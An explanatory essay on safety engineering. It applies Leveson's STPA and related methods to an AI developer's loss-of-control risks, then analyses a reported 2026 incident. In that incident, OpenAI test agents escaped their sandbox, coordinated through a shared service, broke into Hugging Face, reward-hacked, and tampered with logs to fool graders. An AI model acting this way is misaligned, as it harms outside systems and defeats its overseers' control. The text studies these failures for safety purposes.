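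Chater and Loewenstein long believed that cheap measures aimed at individuals could solve large social problems, but in *The i-frame and the s-frame* they call this a mistake. In the abstract, they describe the results of such measures as "disappointingly modest". Their more serious charge is that these measures draw attention and support away from changes to the system, which suits companies that oppose regulation and taxes.

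Loewenstein and two other colleagues had already tested part of this charge in six experiments on what people would support. One policy was a nudge, a measure that steers people's choices without restricting them. It would require large electricity suppliers to enrol customers in a green-energy plan unless the customers opted out. The other policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer. Only 55 per cent supported it when the nudge was also on offer, although they could choose both.

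A dislike of adopting two policies at once can't easily explain this. In another experiment, which stressed the tax's cost to consumers, adding the green-energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent, while adding a nudge towards pension saving left it at 44 per cent. Considering the green-energy nudge first also reduced support for the carbon tax among 641 graduates of a public policy school, by about 17 percentage points. More than half of them had worked in jobs that influenced policy.

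The size of the effect varied, and in three of the carbon-tax comparisons it wasn't statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the last experiment, considering the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70 to 60 per cent. But when the researchers explained how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72 per cent. The explanation hardly affected support for the nudge. So a government can probably use both kinds of policy if it is honest about how little the nudge will achieve.

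Chater and Loewenstein's distinction between individual and system-level measures is less sharp than it looks. The nudge in these experiments is a legal requirement on large electricity suppliers, so it changes the system's rules as well as individuals' choices. A carbon tax works only if individuals and companies respond to the higher price. Their argument is most convincing against measures that ask people to behave better without changing the prices, rules or defaults they face.

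All six experiments asked about hypothetical choices, but Li (2019) found a similar pattern among real regulators. Li used the size cutoffs in the Toxics Release Inventory, and its extension to new industries in 1998, to see how disclosure affected enforcement of the Clean Air Act. Regulators took significantly fewer actions at plants that disclosed their releases, and didn't seem to respond when a plant's reported releases went up or down. They may have had good reason to concentrate on plants that disclosed nothing, but plants appear to have gotten some relief from regulation just for reporting, regardless of the amounts they reported.

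## Analysing an AI developer as a control system

Leverage-point analysis helps people choose which part of a system to change, but it is less useful for checking whether anyone in an organisation can notice a danger in time and has the power to stop it. Nancy Leveson's control-based hazard analysis can help with that check. Safety engineers have traditionally looked for parts that could break, then strengthened them or added spares. Leveson instead treats an accident as a loss of control over how the parts interact, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

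The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When a ferry sailed, the parked cars moved with it, so the devices disabled them. The ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, although the cars, the devices and the ferries had all worked.

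In another of their examples, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software didn't reproduce this, so the pilots braked for longer and harder than they needed to. A manager could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to improve the software.

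### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a system and receives feedback about the result. It chooses commands based on its internal model of that system's current state. Control can fail because the controller decides badly, because its internal model is wrong, because feedback is late or missing, or because a command has no effect. Managers and regulators are controllers too, so one diagram can include both a valve and a government inspector.

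*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. After replacing a reactor's catalyst, operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene to restart it. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

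The two did react, producing gas. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burned off waste gas. This trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. Before the explosion, none of the physical safety equipment had failed.

The Moerdijk operators turned up the heat when it was already too high and didn't use the manual trip switches, which makes them look responsible in hindsight. But they believed the reactor was warming too slowly. They had no training in starting the plant, they thought the alarms were normal, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Other operators with the same training and displays would probably have done much the same, so Johnston's substitution test points to the structure. The changed catalyst had also caused similar incidents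 at other Shell sites, without an explosion, so an investigator could ask who should have passed that information to Moerdijk.

The model fits Moerdijk well, but it would fit almost any accident, because analysts can nearly always say afterwards that somebody should have controlled whatever went wrong. Critics made a similar complaint about Perrow's theory. A fairer test is whether analysts who use the model find dangers in advance that other analysts miss.

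### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding dangers in advance. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual four steps before applying them to an AI developer. NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a simpler first example. The lander used engines to slow its final descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as it touched the ground. It probably crashed in 1999 because the engines stopped too soon.

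Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people in charge find unacceptable, such as a wrecked lander. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For the lander, one hazard is that the engines are off during the final descent, and another is that they are still running after touchdown. Reversing these hazards gives two safety rules, that the engines must run until touchdown and that they must then stop at once.

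Step 2 is to draw the control structure, a map showing what each controller directs, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Here the controller is the landing software. It can fire the engines or shut them down, it gets feedback from sensors in the legs, and it stores an estimate of whether the lander has touched down. A fuller map would include the engineers who wrote the software's requirements and the managers who approved them.

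Step 3 is to ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the lander |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The lander touches down and the software never shuts off the engines |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The software shuts off the engines in mid-air |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software shuts off the engines several seconds after touchdown |
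| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software fires the engines but ends the burn while the lander is still falling too fast |

Step 4 is to work out what could cause each danger. If the engines stop in mid-air, the software may have misinterpreted correct feedback or received false feedback. It may also have correctly ordered the engines to keep firing, but the order never reached them or they had no fuel.

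Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the Mars Polar Lander crash to false feedback. The legs shook as they unfolded, the sensors registered a touchdown, and the software treated the signal as real. According to Leveson and Thomas, this shaking was expected, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, perhaps because nobody planned for the software to be running at that point. Its programmers had started it early to spread out the processor's work. The software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

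An analyst who asked before launch what could cause the software to register a landing too early would have had a good chance of thinking of the legs. A simple fix would have been to have the software ignore the sensors until the legs had finished unfolding. But the problem is much easier to see in hindsight, and before launch it would have been one scenario in a long list.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

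Three older methods are common in industry. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they examine how conditions such as flow or pressure could depart from the design.

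Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Other researchers' results are less favourable. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

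| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the safety requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA did best but took longest, at least for beginners. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because its percentages add up to 100. They therefore measure each method's share of everything the students wrote down, not the share of real dangers it caught, so a method that encouraged long lists would score well. Each method's result also comes from only three group reports.

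*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. The researchers concluded that the results were similar. FMEA found 21 hazards, 8 of which STPA missed. STPA found 22, of which FMEA missed 9 by the researchers' count, or 11 by their table of matches. FMEA did about as well as STPA on software hazards, which STPA's supporters would not expect. A different person carried out each analysis, though, so the differences may reflect the analysts as much as the methods. Sulaman and colleagues also note that people who had helped develop STPA often made the earlier comparisons that favoured it over methods like FMEA.

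The most striking result in STPA's favour comes from a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson describes. An expert HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but missed a flaw in the automatic handling of a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire anticipated its causes, with less than half the people and in less than half the time. But the choice of plant favoured STPA, because HAZOP had already missed a serious flaw there. A fair comparison would also include plants where HAZOP had found the serious flaws, to see whether STPA found them too.

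The results also depend on who does the analysis and when. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other systems-based methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability when the same analysts repeated their work, and the differences between the methods weren't statistically significant. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts use three methods for investigating past accidents, including one by Leveson that is related to STPA. Agreement was again weak to moderate for all three, although different experts agreed significantly more when they used Leveson's.

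An organisation with the resources to do so should therefore probably use both STPA and an older method. STPA's particular strength seems to be that it makes analysts ask what each controller believes and how that belief could be wrong.

### Applying the methods to a typical AI developer

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had already proposed using the method on the most capable AI models. Carlucci and colleagues went further by modelling a whole company. Their imaginary frontier developer builds such models and lets an AI agent write code for its staff. They study the danger of loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

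They based the company on public documents, mainly the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with enacted laws. They also assumed that it already has the usual safeguards, such as monitoring of the agent, human review of its code and limits on what it can access. Then they applied three methods:

- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a plan on paper gives every necessary task an owner, a command and some feedback.
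- STPA looks for ways in which the commands could fail to keep the system safe.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work could combine into a danger, though nothing has failed.

The STECA analysis found four duties that the public documents describe without naming anyone to carry them out. One is updating the policy on what the AI may access. Another is assessing catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of AI and summarising them every quarter. The others are pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. Californian law requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, so it is odd that outsiders can't tell who is responsible for them.

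The documents also describe tools that enforce rules on the agent, but not who writes and revises them. Reviewers check each change to the company's code separately. If nobody is in charge of the rules as a whole, the company may not notice how permissive they have become over a year.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that a duty with no publicly named owner may well have one inside the company. A developer could settle this by stating who holds each power, who deputises for them, and when someone last used it. The Minab strike shows why this matters, since the military and Palantir apparently hadn't agreed who would check for outdated intelligence.

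### Authority to widen but not to narrow

In the documents, a senior safety officer may approve a model for temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with a matching power to withdraw it. The gap looks a little smaller on their own map of the company, where the safety officer also makes general decisions about scaling and can restrict deployment. But no named person has the power to withdraw a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

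That is still an important omission, because withdrawing a model is usually harder than approving it. Engineers will have built their work around it, and other systems may depend on it. One hazard in the STPA analysis is that such dependencies could prevent a safe shutdown. Somebody who has to persuade several departments before acting may also find it easier to wait.

### Stop orders that arrive too late

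For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple map with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineers and the AI agent. They listed six losses and eight hazards, then applied the four questions of step 3 to each command. This produced about 250 scenarios, which they grouped into about 30 types.

In one of them, the safety team orders an agent to stop only after it has done damage. The team may have recognised the problem at once but needed approvals that took too long, or the warning may have sat in a queue. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews flagged activity. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. If two managers then each needed 15 minutes to approve a stop, it could take another 180, even if everyone followed the procedure and the stop button worked.

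Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down, or holding back its work, until the people checking it can keep up. A developer could also let whoever is on duty stop the agent first and seek approval afterwards. But stopping it too readily can also cause problems. The analysis includes scenarios in which a false alarm makes staff less willing to issue or obey the next order, and others in which an abrupt stop leaves a job half finished and the system in a worse state.

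### Safeguards that loosen together

Of the six activities in the FRAM analysis, setting policies and permissions matters most because it affects the other main activities at once: how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code, and how staff monitor it.

Over several months, managers may grant a few exceptions to the access rules. Staff may remove alerts that have never caught anything. The review rules may stay the same while the agent writes far more code for the same number of reviewers to check. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent. Several defences therefore weaken at the same time, which is the drift towards the limit of safety that Rasmussen described.

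Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous change in ten. If they miss changes independently, one dangerous change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate then doubles to two in ten, the number that get through rises sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000. Far more could get through if the safeguards also start to miss the same changes because they all rely on the same outdated assumptions.

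Some of the loosening can happen as soon as the company replaces the model with a more capable one, because the monitoring may still be designed for the old one. Review can also become less independent without anybody relaxing a rule. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code tend to check that the two match instead of judging the code for themselves. And as the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, its habits increasingly become the standard for judging its later work.

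All of this is a prediction. FRAM's users normally watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how the work is meant to go. They did discard two patterns that seemed unrealistic or amounted to ordinary software quality problems, so they weren't simply collecting everything that could go wrong. A developer could test the rest with its own records, by tracking the number and age of exceptions to its rules, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and showing the details only to an auditor, since the details could help an attacker. (Current disclosure laws generally don't require such figures.)

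### Deciding what to fix first

A company with 30 types of scenario and the budget to deal with five must choose among them, and STPA offers little help with that choice. Kroll and colleagues report Leveson's view that the probability of an accident is unknowable. She measures risk by how well the controls enforce the safety rules. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings. A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so they have no past rate to work from, and they think estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision.

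FMEA does rank failures, but the ranking can mislead. In Sulaman and colleagues' version, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. An attacker posing as one of the car's measuring devices scored 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection. Its total of 15 out of 125 was far below the 80 that some other faults scored. Because the likelihood score was a guess, the ranking could be wrong.

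A developer can make some choices without knowing how likely each scenario is. Naming a person who can withdraw a model takes very little effort and would help in many of the scenarios, so the developer could do that first. Slowing down every agent is expensive, so it would be worth first measuring how long stop orders take.

The hardest case is an agent that deliberately works against its controls. FRAM is based on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't suit this case. STPA can include deliberate causes, according to Leveson, but only if the analysts think of them. Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether STPA will also be useful for AI. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests of the AI model itself.

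They also used one copy of a language model to draft the 250 scenarios and another to group them, and checked the scenarios themselves. They warn that this may have skewed what they considered. The shortcut is reasonable for outside researchers, but a developer should be more careful. One of their eight hazards is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria for judging it, and a developer would create that hazard by letting its own model write the list of hazards.

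Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed such an analysis becomes, the more easily people mistake passing it for being safe. One precaution is to have two teams analyse the same company separately and compare their lists of hazards before anyone signs off. Analysts tend to agree only weakly, so each team would probably find some that the other had missed.

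## One AI incident explained four ways

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. People have since attributed the incident variously to the models' dispositions, engineers' errors, an organisation that lost track of its own warnings, and pressure on the whole industry.

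The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve a secret answer. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. Each agent should have been working alone and offline.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared internal service for downloading software, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Around 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

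According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. The direct harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account in which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test.

OpenAI's chronology shows several chances to stop the agents.

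| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages, and some reached the internet | One internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders linked it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board. On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it |
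| 7–8 July | Agents found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages | OpenAI had just restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

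Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models had presumably been getting credit on some of the other 700 tasks for answers they found in ways the test doesn't allow.

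The agents gained nothing from the break-in. They had already worked out how to produce the secret answers, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got them. But the agents expected the grader to check, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

### The models' dispositions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Fortune (2026) that AI models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable", and that he expects more incidents like this one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a narrower explanation, listing four habits that contributed to the incident: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals.

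The best evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI's review of its training records, which found that models had earned rewards for getting around their limits. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so the model probably already had a habit that OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded before the July test.

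Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90 per cent joined in once they had the opportunity. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but thought it would help the group. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent tampered with them in small trials. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automatic grader, not people. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, likewise said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

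The 90 per cent figure exaggerates how willing a typical agent was. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that had spent four hours on the board were mostly ones already looking for ways to cheat. Johnston's substitution test doesn't help much, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the model or the arrangement was responsible. A better test would put a different model in the same position, which made a large difference in Vaid's experiments. Only 5 per cent of the agents on the board were copies of Sol, but we can't tell which model was more inclined to join without knowing how many copies of each took the test.

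This explanation also leaves out how much the set-up matters. OpenAI later measured how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that its customers use. This is evidence against the claim that the models are uncontrollable, at least for now. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave 7 of the 700 attackers. Those 7 would have had far less help from one another, though one success might have been enough.

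If the models' dispositions are the problem, the remedy is to change the models. OpenAI locked the research model away. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that the right remedy depends on what the model was doing. A simple filter will stop a model that was confused, but a model that was trying to get past its limits will find a way around it.

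The evidence from July is mixed. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the task. When another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation, which looks like misplaced trust. But other agents called the attack arguably unauthorised and carried on anyway, so a simple filter might not have stopped them for long.

### Engineers' errors

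According to Townhall, a conservative opinion site, a September 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* concluded that the incident was chiefly a human failure. In Townhall's summary, engineers disabled safeguards, recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness, and chose not to intervene. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also points out that people chose the goal, the tools and the permissions. He adds that a prompt can tell a model to stay inside a boundary, but a network rule can enforce it.

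Others found carelessness at other companies as well as OpenAI. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* identifies OpenAI's weak protections and Hugging Face's vulnerable database as two big lapses. The agents also reached accounts on other services. For some of these, "the front door was left open", said Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

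These errors explain why the agents had a way out. Many of the agents shared login details for the software service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but hadn't turned them on for these tests.

OpenAI's chronology only partly supports the claim that engineers watched and did nothing. On 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue. But on 5 July, responders shut down the service and closed the routes they had found. The agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. Nothing in the chronology suggests that anyone at OpenAI was watching when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

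The 27 June decision is hard to judge without knowing what the staff saw. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the staff may have thought suspicious activity from that test was normal. Many competent people might have made the same decision. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's instructions or said whether anyone disagreed, so any answer to the substitution test would be a guess.

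The decision to restart on 7 July looks worse. By then, responders knew that agents had seized control of a shared service. They could have seen that there would probably be another flaw without predicting what it would be. Still, whoever approved the restart may not have known that the agents were working together.

Some of what looks like error was also a reasonable safety measure. OpenAI ran the software service partly so that agents wouldn't need to contact outside sites directly, but the agents used it to get out. This resembles the pattern Perrow saw at Three Mile Island.

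It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins says the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

The obvious remedy for bad engineering is to improve it. OpenAI says it is putting risky work behind two separate layers of network isolation, removing routes to the internet and regularly using its own models to attack its defences. Discipline is a less promising remedy. Punishing whoever let the test continue on 27 June would make the next person on call more cautious, but it would also give them a reason to write less in the log.

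### Warnings that didn't reach the right people

One team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in late May, and responders found the message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or how much the messages mattered.

The incident fits Leveson's account of how control fails. The leaders could and did take the service offline. But they apparently thought they were dealing only with a compromised service, when a large group of agents was also sharing what it learned. The information that could have corrected them was elsewhere in the company. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but agents had a new one running about a day after the tests restarted.

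David Robinson thinks the problem goes deeper than lost messages. He helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

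Robinson objects to OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and then improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that an ordinary human error can't cause a disaster. He also thinks culture needs more attention than particular rules or laws. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

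The events of early July fit his description well. OpenAI found a breach, repaired it and restarted two days later. Each such repair can make the next run seem safer than it is, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins. But nuclear plants are a questionable model, since they were Perrow's main example of a system bound to have accidents. Also, Robinson's job was to report on launches, but this incident came mainly from a model OpenAI never planned to launch.

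An organisational explanation leaves out why the agents attacked anything. If the May warning had reached the right person, OpenAI might have stopped the July break-in, but the model would still have had the same tendencies. The explanation also suits OpenAI because it names nobody. The company admits to weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, but it hasn't identified the team that saw the messages in May or said whom that team told. Outsiders can't tell which job needs to change, as with the 11 September commission that Thompson criticised.

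The remedy is to decide in advance who must be told about a warning and who can act on it. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules would fill a gap like the ones Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' public documents. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now also requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools.

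The most important change is that OpenAI's responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove the danger, whereas at OpenAI the people who want to continue the activity have to show that it is safe.

Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning, so agents could still run for about an hour before a pause. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. At that rate, stopping the attack after the first hour would have prevented more than 98 per cent of them.

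OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have achieved little under the old default. When an alert reached the staff on call on 27 June, they let the run continue.

### Pressure on the whole industry

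Robinson describes OpenAI as a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that other labs also work with far less redundancy than nuclear plants and airports. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the hack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a speedy rollout of its latest model. Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has criticised the idea of "racing forward at all costs" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

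Other developers have had similar trouble, which suggests that OpenAI's own staff or culture was not the main cause. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments.

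So OpenAI's own failings can't fully explain why AI agents break out of tests, but this doesn't prove that competition is responsible. The companies train their models in broadly similar ways and sometimes test them with safeguards lowered, and either practice could produce similar incidents even without competition. Anthropic also reported finding its cases after OpenAI's disclosure, so a company with nothing to report may not have looked as hard.

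The incident's size does seem particular to OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). The unusually persistent research model, the service that agents shared and the missed warnings probably account for much of the difference.

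There is also no direct evidence that pressure affected the key decisions. OpenAI has published nothing about 27 June or 7 July comparable to the testimony about schedule worries before Challenger. Delaying one internal test for a few days would also presumably have been a much smaller setback than delaying a launch. Competition could still have mattered earlier, for example by influencing how much OpenAI spent on isolating its research systems.

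If pressure on the whole industry is the cause, the remedy has to cover every company. According to Tom's Hardware, Elon Musk has joined Amodei and Altman in backing a slowdown. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use, called Amodei's concerns a distraction. He said labs whose experiments had become unsafe should shut down, and pointed to the civil and criminal liability they might already face.

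OpenAI did pause some work on its own initiative. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and the company was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI said the break-in was only one reason for these measures. It had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, so the pause is only partial evidence of what a company will do after an accident.

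### What outsiders could investigate

The three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, nearly all about how the agents behaved and why, and the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. Its scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its warnings. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the models' dispositions. For the other explanations, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account and on its critics.

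The inquiry had serious limits even in what it could establish about the models. The researchers couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

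OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied a selection of about 285 transcripts for it. It later invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much fuller set. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's investigator, wrote that their understanding of what the agents wanted "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its conclusions might have been quite different.

Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most to lose chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR took no payment for the work and says that OpenAI removed nothing important from the report beyond what the report notes. But METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. Reporting systems for nurses and pilots face the same problem, because investigators who depend on voluntary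 disclosure have a reason to be lenient with those who disclose.

METR had proposed a more thorough approach in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms of its inquiry with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes the proposal, companies would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

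An investigation like this could take weeks or months, but it could answer questions the inquiry had to leave open. If a copy of the research model that had never earned rewards for getting around its limits behaved well in the same test, that would be strong evidence that training caused the problem. If the copy still attacked outside systems, OpenAI's new training might not be enough.

The proposal is less suited to testing the organisational explanation. It covers which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, but its main questions are about the models. To learn why the warnings failed, investigators would need the on-call records for 27 June, the messages the May team sent, and the name of whoever approved the restart. Evaluators working permanently inside the company might see some of this. Alabama's attorney general has also sent OpenAI a subpoena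 that could compel it to hand over records METR could only request.

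## Competition between AI developers as a cause of risk

After AI agents from several companies broke out of their tests in 2026, some critics blamed the pressure those companies put on one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts tend to miss such causes. Analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, analysts who use them tend to propose remedies aimed at one person, such as training a careless engineer or deterring a criminal.

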